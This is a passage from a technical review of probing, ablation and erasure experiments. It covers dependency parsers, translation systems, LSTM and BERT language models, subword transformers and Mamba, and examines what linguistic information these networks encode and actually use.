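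Parsing accuracy was about the same with composition (82.8%) as without it (83.0%). In a sentence like "she has chased the cat", the parser normally attaches *has* to *chased*, and drops the vector for *has*, before it attaches *she*. Composition gives the parser agreement information for attaching *she* that the main verb's token vector seems to lack. Since overall accuracy did not improve, De Lhoneux and colleagues conclude that either this information is unimportant for parsing or some drawback of the method cancels its benefit. The benefit may also be too small to show in an average over all words, since few words are subjects of verb groups. Accuracy on those subjects alone would be a better test.

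### Removing parts of a parser or translation system

An added layer can also seem useless because another part of the network already does the same job. De Lhoneux, Ballesteros and Nivre (2019), in *Recursive Subtree Composition in LSTM-Based Dependency Parsing*, tested this in nine languages with a parser that composed the vectors of every head and its dependents. Composition did not reliably help the full parser. They then retrained the parser without one direction of the BiLSTM. Composition recovered a substantial part of the accuracy lost by removing the forward LSTM, but little of the larger loss from removing the backward LSTM.

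The forward LSTM and composition therefore seem to provide similar information, mostly about the part of the sentence that the parser has already processed. Only the backward LSTM provides much information about the words still to come. Removing it hurt the parser most in languages where heads tend to follow their dependents, such as Japanese and Chinese (the correlation was −0.84). Testing composition only in the full parser would not have shown that it can provide useful information.

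Static inputs can overlap in the same way. *What's Going On in Neural Constituency Parsers?* (2018) describes a parser that uses type and character vectors to divide English sentences into nested phrases. The researchers retrained it with different inputs and measured F1 on the Penn Treebank.

| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Type and character vectors | 92.22 |
| Type vectors only | 91.44 |
| Type vectors and part-of-speech tags | 92.09 |
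| Type vectors, character vectors and tags | 92.24 |
| Character vectors only, with a larger character LSTM | 92.24 |

Part-of-speech tags can replace character vectors with almost no loss in performance, and a somewhat larger character LSTM can make up for removing the type vectors. Smith and colleagues found similar overlap in their dependency parser, where any two of pretrained word vectors, character vectors and part-of-speech tags worked almost as well as all three for many kinds of words.

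These results show which inputs a parser can do without after retraining, but not which inputs the original parser used. A parser with both type and character vectors may rely heavily on the type vectors even though a retrained parser can manage without them.

Removal is more informative when researchers combine it with a probe. Older parsers depended on explicit rules about which kinds of phrase can contain which others, but the phrase parser has none. A classifier trained on the parser's frozen phrase vectors predicted the label of the enclosing phrase with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 43.3% from the phrase's own label alone, which showed that the vectors contain information about the surrounding structure. The researchers then removed the requirement that the predicted phrases form a tree, and retrained the parser to judge each phrase independently. The retrained parser had an F1 of 92.20,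 and 94.5% of its outputs were still valid trees, which showed that it could produce consistent structures without being forced to.

The most direct removal experiment for comparing static and token vectors is to take away the recurrent layers that read the sentence. *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (2019) compares translation systems with and without an encoder. Without an encoder, the decoder's attention uses static vectors directly, with only a code for each word's position added. The systems translated from Finnish into English and were scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

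| System | With encoder | Without encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, with attention | 15.9 | 12.5 |
| Recurrent, without attention | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| Transformer | 18.9 | 15.9 |

Removing the encoder from the recurrent system with attention lowers its score by 3.4 points, or about a fifth. Context in the source vectors clearly matters for translation, but a system whose decoder reads only static vectors keeps most of the score. In the transformer without an encoder, the decoder spreads its attention over more source words, which suggests that it makes up for some of the missing context. The loss from removing the encoder is therefore probably smaller than the encoder's contribution to the original system.

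Removing an encoder also makes the network smaller. A complete transformer with only 64.3 million parameters scored 18.2, higher than the 71.4-million-parameter version without an encoder, so size was not the main reason the transformer's score fell. The recurrent systems had no such check, and removing their encoder cut the parameters from 91.5 to 64.3 million. With a single encoder layer, the transformer recovered 1.7 of the 3 points it had lost.

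### Supplying case to a parser

Vania and colleagues added information instead of removing it. Their probes had shown that the parser's recurrent layers inferred case from the sentence, but imperfectly. If the parser needs case, supplying it should therefore improve the parses.

They added the case label to the end of each word as an extra letter and retrained the parser. The label came either from the treebank or from a separate tagger. They also trained a multi-task parser with four recurrent layers instead of two. The lower two layers learned both to predict case and to support parsing, while the upper two supported only parsing. The table gives the percentage of words in the test data with the correct head and dependency label.

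| Parser | Czech | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters only | 90.6 | 84.5 | 92.4 |
| Multi-task | 91.0 | 84.4 | 92.6 |
| Characters and predicted case | 91.8 | 86.4 | 93.3 |
| Characters and correct case | 91.9 | 86.9 | 93.5 |
| Full correct morphology | 92.0 | 86.5 | 93.3 |

In all three languages, giving the parser correct case alone makes it as accurate, or nearly as accurate, as giving it every morphological feature. This agrees with the probe results and is better evidence that case matters for parsing, because the experiment measures the parser's own accuracy.

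The multi-task parser gave the more surprising result. It predicted case more accurately than the separate tagger, at 96.6% against 95.2% in Czech, 91.4% against 90.8% in German and 96.5% against 95.9% in Russian. Yet it parsed less accurately than the parser that received the tagger's predictions, by 0.8 points in Czech, 2.0 in German and 0.7 in Russian. Vania and colleagues conclude that the multi-task parser must encode case but does not learn to use it effectively.

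In Czech, the multi-task parser gained only 0.4 points over the character-only parser, while predicted case labels gave a gain of 1.2. Probing the multi-task parser's lower layers would find excellent information about case, which might wrongly suggest that the parser benefits from it as much as from a case label.

The separate tagger was trained on only 75% of the training sentences to guard against overfitting, so the multi-task parser may have predicted case better partly because it had more data. This doesn't explain why it parsed worse. The pipeline also had an entire extra network for tagging, whereas the multi-task parser used shared layers for both tasks. Training its lower layers to predict case may have left them with less of the other information that was useful for parsing. In the German development data both differences were reversed, though only by 0.6 points for case and 0.1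 for parsing, so the German result is less secure than the other two.

The improvement from supplying case shows that better information about case would help the parser, but not how much the character-only parser relied on the case information that probes found in its token vectors.

### Removing gender from the target language

Probes on the recurrent states of Bisazza and Tump's translation system predicted French gender best when the target language was Italian, which both resembles French and marks gender on many words. To find out which of these properties mattered, they replaced every gender-marked Italian word with its masculine form and trained a new system on the same French sentences.

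French gender became much harder to predict from the recurrent states. The French input had not changed, and the modified Italian was still closely related to French, so the encoder must originally have learned to represent gender largely because the decoder had to mark it in the output. Comparing vectors within one network could not have established this causal link.

The BLEU score was 33.2 for the modified Italian and 32.6 for ordinary Italian, a small rise that Bisazza and Tump attribute to the smaller target vocabulary. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the system no longer had to choose genders, which made the modified text easier to match. Still, they suggest that the system can translate everything else with little information about French gender in the encoder.

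This seems to conflict with the result of Ravichander and colleagues, whose networks retained properties that were useless for their task. The different starting vectors may explain this. Their BiLSTMs mostly began with GloVe vectors that already contained the properties, so the networks could keep them without having to learn them. The French system began with random type vectors, and its recurrent layers had to learn to represent gender in a form that let a probe identify it in new words. Training encouraged this much less once the output no longer contained gender.

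Bisazza and Tump also trained one system to translate into all three languages, with a tag at the start of each French sentence to indicate the target. Averaged over the target languages, probes predicted gender with 77% accuracy from this system's recurrent states, compared with 68% for the separate systems. Its BLEU scores were slightly lower, but this does not show that the extra gender information was harmful or useless, because the shared system also had to divide its capacity between three languages.

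### Changing activations in an LSTM language model

All these experiments compare separately trained networks, and each network can adapt during training to whatever the experiment changes. Changing the numbers inside one trained network avoids this problem because the rest of the network cannot adapt.

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) made such a change to a two-layer LSTM language model that Kristina Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. The test is whether the model gives the correct form of the next verb a higher probability than the incorrect one. The model reads from left to right and has not yet reached the verb, so it cannot use the verb's spelling. It has to get information about number from the subject, at least four words back.

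Giulianelli and colleagues first trained probes to predict the verb's number from the model's cells and outputs. In sentences where the model went on to choose the wrong verb form, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared. The researchers therefore stopped the model after the subject, compared the probe's prediction with the correct number, and calculated how the cells and outputs would have to change to reduce the probe's error. They then moved the values slightly in that direction and let the model continue.

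The model's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on sentences from real text, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions with the same grammar. In the example "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the model had given *suggest* a slightly higher probability than *suggests*. The change reversed this, mainly by making *suggest* less likely. The effect persisted through the following words, and the probabilities of other words hardly changed.

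The experiment is good evidence that the model uses at least part of what the probes detect, because changing an accidental pattern that the model ignored should not have affected its choice of verb. However, there were only 41 original sentences, so the 7.3-point rise amounts to three sentences. The result on the 369 nonsense sentences is more convincing, with about 18 more correct. A comparison with random changes of the same size would have strengthened the evidence. The method requires the correct answer in advance, so it shows what the model uses but does not offer a practical way to improve it.

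Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied the same model in more detail. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn and tested it on generated sentences, 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. Two units in the second layer stood out. The table gives the percentage of correct verb forms, and a dash means accuracy fell by less than 10%.

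| Example | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |

Without unit 776, the LSTM does badly when a singular noun separates a plural subject from its verb. Removing unit 988 causes the same problem when the subject is singular and the intervening noun is plural. In these units, the input gate lets the subject's number into the cell when the subject arrives. The forget gate then stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, which protects the stored value from the second noun until the verb.

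Another unit, 1150, seems to control this. It is active from the subject to the verb, even when a clause comes between them. Its connections to the two number units are among the strongest those units receive, and these connections push the units' forget gates open and their input gates shut.

Lakretz and colleagues also found number information elsewhere in the network. A linear classifier could predict the subject's number from all the other units together, but its predictions reversed after a second noun with a different number, because these units encode the number of the most recent noun. Removing ten of them harmed performance on the easier sentences significantly more than removing ten random units.

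Probing the whole layer just after the subject would show that it contains the subject's number, but not that the network has one mechanism for nearby verbs and another for distant ones. Removing single units and testing the model only on simple sentences would falsely suggest that neither unit 776 nor unit 988 matters, because the short-distance units can handle agreement in those sentences.

A singular subject gives unit 988 a strongly negative value, and a plural subject probably leaves it closer to zero. Setting the unit to zero may therefore make a singular subject look more like a plural one, instead of just removing the information about number. This would explain why the change affects only sentences with singular subjects.

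The language model has to predict the verb's form, so it needs to carry the subject's number forward. The parser of de Lhoneux and colleagues has less need to do this because it receives the verb as input.

### Erasing a property from the vectors

Researchers can remove individual units from an LSTM when those units clearly encode grammatical number. Most properties are spread over many units, so researchers have to erase a pattern across them instead. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed from the vectors everything the probe responded to, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could beat the majority baseline, then measured how well BERT's final layer could still predict words from the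 altered vectors.

Any damage to the vectors can make predictions worse, regardless of which property it was meant to remove, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy when it receives the word itself as well as its context. With unchanged vectors, BERT predicts about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | Word prediction after random removal |
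|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes predicted phrase boundaries with over 83% accuracy, compared with baselines of about 59%, but erasing this information did not worsen word prediction. The sentence-comparison networks showed the same difference between what a network encodes and what it uses. Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the effect of erasing it, although they tested only six properties, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

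When the word is visible, BERT mainly has to reproduce it, so part of the damage may come from losing the word's identity. When the word is hidden, BERT has to predict it from context. Erasing coarse part-of-speech information in this setting lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random removal lowered it only to 54.6%. The loss was largest for grammatical words. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as *the*, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns.

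Erasure can also test claims about location. When the word was visible, probes could predict coarse part of speech with more than 80% accuracy from every layer of BERT. But erasing it did the most damage in the eleventh of the twelve layers, where performance fell 41 points more than after random removal. Probes on later layers could recover most of the information after it was erased from one of the first seven layers. A property can therefore be easy to extract from a layer where removing it does little harm, either because the network uses it elsewhere or because later layers can reconstruct it.

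The figures for dependency labels are much less reliable. BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing as many random directions was nearly as harmful. Even when Elazar and colleagues gave the correct dependency labels back to the network and retrained its final layer, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, compared with at least 92.7% in the other five cases.

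Probes tend to use features that are only correlated with a property, so erasing what a probe has found may remove those features too. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that this happens even in a set-up designed to make the probe learn only the intended property.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, measured how much this matters. They repeated the BERT experiment with the original method and two more precise ones. For each label, mean projection removes only the direction of the difference between that label's average vector and the average for all other labels. LEACE removes everything a linear probe could use, while changing the rest of the vector much less. For dependency labels, both methods remove 41 directions instead of several hundred.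 The table gives word-prediction accuracy in per cent, which was 94.1% before anything was removed.

| Property | Original method | Random removal, as many directions | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| Part of speech, fine tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Part of speech, coarse tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 90.2 |

In this repetition, random removal was more harmful than the original method for two of the three properties, so most of the large losses are not evidence about dependency labels or fine tags. For the more precise methods, removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 93.7% and 94.1%. The losses from these methods are therefore good evidence that word prediction depends on the properties, but they are far smaller. For dependency labels, the loss falls from about 85 points to between 7 and 15.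 The losses from the two precise methods still differ by a factor of two, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the erasure method.

Linear erasure can also leave information that a later, non-linear layer could use. If the network's performance stays the same, the property may be unnecessary or still available in another form.

With these precautions, the same method could test whether the parser of de Lhoneux and colleagues uses the agreement information in its token vectors. Researchers could erase agreement from the vectors of finite verbs without retraining, remove the same number of random directions as a control, and compare how often the parser still attaches subjects to the right verb. Sentences with several possible subjects that differ in number would be the most useful, because agreement could change the parser's answer.

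## The same comparison in transformer language models and newer recurrent models

Since the ELMo experiments, probing research has moved mostly to transformers. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of work on syntax in these models, found that 85% of the 147 probing studies it checked reported recovering syntactic information. Comparing static and token vectors is harder in a transformer than in a BiLSTM because the transformer's lowest layer often has no vector for a whole word.

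### Subword pieces and a running sum

A transformer language model reads text as pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually one piece, and rarer words are split into several. Each piece has a learned input embedding, which is a type vector for that piece, and there is usually no character encoder. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 splits about 36% of the words in its English data and BERT splits about 7%.

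Each layer then adds an update to the vector at every position:

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = h_i^{(l)} + u_i^{(l)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h_i^{(L)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} u_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(0)}$ is the input embedding of piece $i$, and $u_i^{(l)}$ is what layer $l$ adds. The update combines attention, which draws on other positions, with a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Some models, including BERT, also rescale the sum at each step. The embedding therefore has a direct path to the top of the network. In a plain LSTM, the input passes through weights and gates at every layer, and ELMo had only one such direct connection, between its two recurrent layers. Even with a direct path, the embedding may not stay recoverable, because later updates can cancel it or become much larger than it.

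The embedding of a word's last piece, which many studies probe, may carry little information about the word. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that models assemble a vector for the whole word at its last piece, drawing partly on the feed-forward layers. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) located this process in layer 1 of Llama 2 7B. Across twelve models, the process took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding and five to ten in models that use the older method of learning a vector for each position.

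A rise in accuracy between the input and a middle layer can come from the word's other pieces, from facts about the word that the feed-forward layers add, or from the rest of the sentence. In the BiLSTM experiments, "after context" referred only to information from the rest of the sentence. Many large models also process text only from left to right, so their context includes only the earlier words.

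Researchers have used different static baselines. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText vectors, which cover whole words, while Hewitt and colleagues conditioned on RoBERTa's own lowest layer. Another option is to give the network a word without a sentence, so that the vector at every layer depends only on the word.

### Isolated words, a template and fifty sentences

In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) compared vectors from isolated words with two kinds of vectors from sentences. They used five bidirectional encoders, such as BERT, and five left-to-right decoders with 14 to 32 billion parameters. They probed for 58 properties of English words, such as how concrete or pleasant a word is and how early people learn it. Most of these properties were human ratings or reaction times.

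They extracted each word's vector at the input and after every block, using three methods. The first gave the model the word alone. The second put it in the sentence "What is the meaning of the word [word]?" The third averaged the word's vectors over 50 sentences of web text. If a word had several pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors.

Linear probes then predicted each property for words that they had not been trained on. Tikhomirova and Wulff measured the share of variation explained, $R^2$, and subtracted the result of the same procedure with the scores shuffled among the words:

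$$R^2_{sel} = R^2_{obs} - R^2_{rand}$$

Vectors from sentences gave higher selectivity than vectors from isolated words for all 58 properties, with a median gain of 0.112. The extraction method also changed where the properties seemed to be. With isolated words, selectivity varied more between layers and peaked later. With sentences, it stayed at 80 to 90% of its peak through large parts of the network. A researcher who used only isolated words could therefore conclude that a property is found only in a few later layers, when vectors from sentences show that it is accessible in almost all of them. The differences between extraction methods were about as large as those between models.

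A likely explanation for the gain is that a network trained on running text processes a word less well on its own, because such input is unusual. The gain isn't information about a particular sentence, since the properties belong to word types and each method gives one vector per word. The template also adds no information for the probe, because it is the same for every word. Averaging over 50 sentences may also add information about the words that usually appear nearby. Testing words in isolation therefore probably underestimates what a network can derive from the word itself, and a fixed template may be the fairer static baseline.

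Across models, accessibility in averaged vectors peaked in earlier layers for word frequency than for concreteness or pleasantness. The order of the properties in these vectors also correlated at more than 0.30 between every pair of models. No property had its highest selectivity in the final layer of any model.

Which layer is best also depends on the measure. In the encoders, the last fifth of the layers contained 7.4% of the best layers by selectivity but 29.7% by plain $R^2$. This may be partly because selectivity subtracts the $R^2$ of a probe trained on shuffled scores. Since the test words are new, memorising the shuffled scores does not help this probe, and it can only do worse than a constant guess. Its $R^2$ ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, and subtracting these negative values raises selectivity most where the probe overfits most.

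RoBERTa's input embeddings already contain information about word meaning before the first transformer block processes them. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) sorted these embeddings into 200 clusters and found that the clusters reflected ratings of words for pleasantness, concreteness and three other properties.

### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

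Li and Subramani probed 25 transformers in up to six languages for a word's lexeme, such as *walk* for *walked*, and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. They used the vector of the word's last subword token and ran a control task with random labels. The table shows the linear probes' accuracy on English, in per cent. The control figures are the published accuracies minus the published selectivities.

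| Model and task | Input | Quarter depth | Half depth | Three-quarter depth | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, inflection | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| BERT-Base, inflection control | 58.6 | 48.5 | 42.1 | 37.0 | 34.2 |
| BERT-Base, lexeme | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, inflection | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, inflection control | 87.1 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 50.2 | 46.5 |
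| Llama-3-8B, lexeme | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |

Inflection is easy to predict from the input layer onward, and accuracy rises by only four to six points by quarter depth. In Llama, selectivity rises much more over the same layers, from 4.1 to 51.6 points, almost entirely because accuracy on the control task falls sharply. Inflection can be predicted from the static input layer with 91% accuracy, even though its low selectivity suggests that it contains nearly no grammatical information.

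Vector length also accounts for part of the difference in selectivity between models' input layers. Control accuracy at the input layer was about 59% in BERT-Base and GPT-2 Small, whose vectors have 768 numbers, and between 77% and 93% in the models whose vectors have 4,096.

Selectivity for lexemes was low at all depths, and Li and Subramani infer that the high accuracy in early layers comes mostly from surface correlations. But a probe has to learn which forms belong to which lexeme, so the real task also relies largely on memorization. Their Chinese data contain 11,184 lexemes and 11,237 word forms, which is nearly one form per lexeme. The real labels are therefore almost as arbitrary as the random ones, and selectivity was within about 0.3 points of zero. In Russian, which has nearly three forms per lexeme, selectivity reached 22 points.

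Lexeme accuracy in BERT fell by 35 points between the input and the final layer, despite the direct path. A probe with a hidden layer still reached 62.9% at the final layer, so some of the information was still present but harder to extract. The path does seem to matter, because in the middle layers, probes on the running sum identified roughly 60 to 90% of lexemes, while probes on the output of attention alone identified only 20 to 40%. Li and Subramani averaged the attention heads in each layer, which may have obscured some of the information in individual heads.

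The Russian results show that the input layer can be a very poor static baseline. In Qwen2.5-7B, lexeme accuracy was 31.5% at the input and 96.0% at quarter depth. In Goldfish, a small model trained only on Russian, it was 89.6% and 85.4%. Both models read the same sentences, so context does not easily explain why accuracy rose 64 points in one and fell four in the other. Qwen's vocabulary has to cover many languages and presumably splits Russian words into more pieces, so the last piece would often contain only an ending. Qwen's input embeddings already gave 85.0% accuracy on inflection, which fits this explanation. Most of Qwen's apparent gain from context would then come from the rest of the word.

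### What the input embedding reveals about spelling

In the parser of de Lhoneux and colleagues, a character encoder made agreement almost fully predictable. A transformer with subword input has to learn spelling indirectly. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested how much spelling information the embeddings contain in four models of about 7 billion parameters. They selected subwords that begin a word and have at least five letters, and trained a separate non-linear probe for each of the first five letters. They tested the probes on subwords not used in training, so memorising the training examples could not help.

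In Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5, the probes identified the first letter with over 80% accuracy but did steadily worse on later ones. In Amber, which has the smallest vocabulary, they did much worse even on the first letter. Yet Llama 3 spelled 94.4% of the pieces perfectly when prompted with examples. The embeddings clearly identify the piece, so the network must be able to recover the remaining letters from what it has learned about that piece.

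Hiraoka and Inui also probed the higher layers and found a sharp rise in accuracy at about 45% of the network's depth in Llama 3. They used the vector at the position just before each letter of the model's answer, with the earlier letters already in the prompt. The result therefore shows where the network prepares its next letter, which may not be where the word's own vector gains spelling information. It still shows that information about a word type can first become accessible far above the input, even when it doesn't come from the sentence.

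Some newer designs change the static input again. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) restores a kind of character vector by averaging each piece's embedding with one built from its first 16 bytes. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes a module that looks up stored vectors for short sequences of pieces, adjusts them to the current token vector, and adds them at a later layer. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) examines a similar mechanism. In models with such lookups, the lowest layer no longer contains everything the network looks up rather than computes from context.

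### Mamba and other recurrent models

Recurrent networks have meanwhile returned in new forms. Mamba, the best known, keeps a fixed-size state $S_t$ and updates it at each token:

$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, b_t x_t^\top$$

Here $x_t$ comes from the current token's vector, $b_t$ controls how $x_t$ enters the state, and the gate $\Delta_t$ sets how much is written. A larger $\Delta_t$ also makes $a_t$ smaller, so the model keeps less of the old state. Unlike an LSTM, Mamba computes its gates from the current token's vector alone. Its blocks add their outputs to a running sum, as transformer blocks do.

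Few published studies probe these models for grammatical properties layer by layer, and none seem to do so for xLSTM, a recent extension of the LSTM. The available studies mostly measure other things. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested the vectors from each layer on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In Mamba, as in transformers, a layer near the middle usually did better than the last layer.

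Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, probed for the position of an answer in a long text, which no static vector could contain. The models read 35 key-value pairs and a question about one of them, and a linear probe on the last token's vector chose among 11 possible positions. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 94.2% for five transformers, 65.0% for nine recurrent models and 99.0% for six hybrids of the two. Accuracy peaked before the final layer in every model. The recurrent models did worst when the answer was in the middle of the text, where their accuracy was 40.7%, compared with 88.2% for the transformers. The models differed in both training and architecture, so architecture may not account for the whole gap.

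In a recurrent model, the state can be probed as well as the token vectors. *Lost in State Space* (2026) used a probe to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical from a frozen Mamba with 130 million parameters. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.25 with the correct labels when its input was the average of the token vectors, and exactly 0 in all three runs when its input was the final state. An exact zero each time suggests that the probe always gave the same answer, so the result may reflect a failure of training more than an absence of grammatical information in the state.

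In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) combined probes with interventions. They gave two Mamba-2 models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a name followed by a phone book, and asked for that person's number. Because the name comes first, the model could in principle store only the matching entry. In a second version, a marker word came directly before the target entry.

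Only context determines whether a digit belongs to the requested number, but in the marked version that context is close by. Linear probes on that version could distinguish target digits from others after one or two layers. Without the marker, their accuracy levelled off only after nearly ten layers, and the gates took several more layers to reflect the difference.

Yarden and colleagues then copied the gate values for the target's ten digits from the marked version into the unmarked one. This raised the models' accuracy almost to the level of the marked version, and copying in the other direction lowered it to the level of the unmarked one. Most of the improvement came from gates in the early and middle layers. In some of these layers, the probes could already detect the target in the token vectors, but the gates, which control what is stored, did not yet respond to it.
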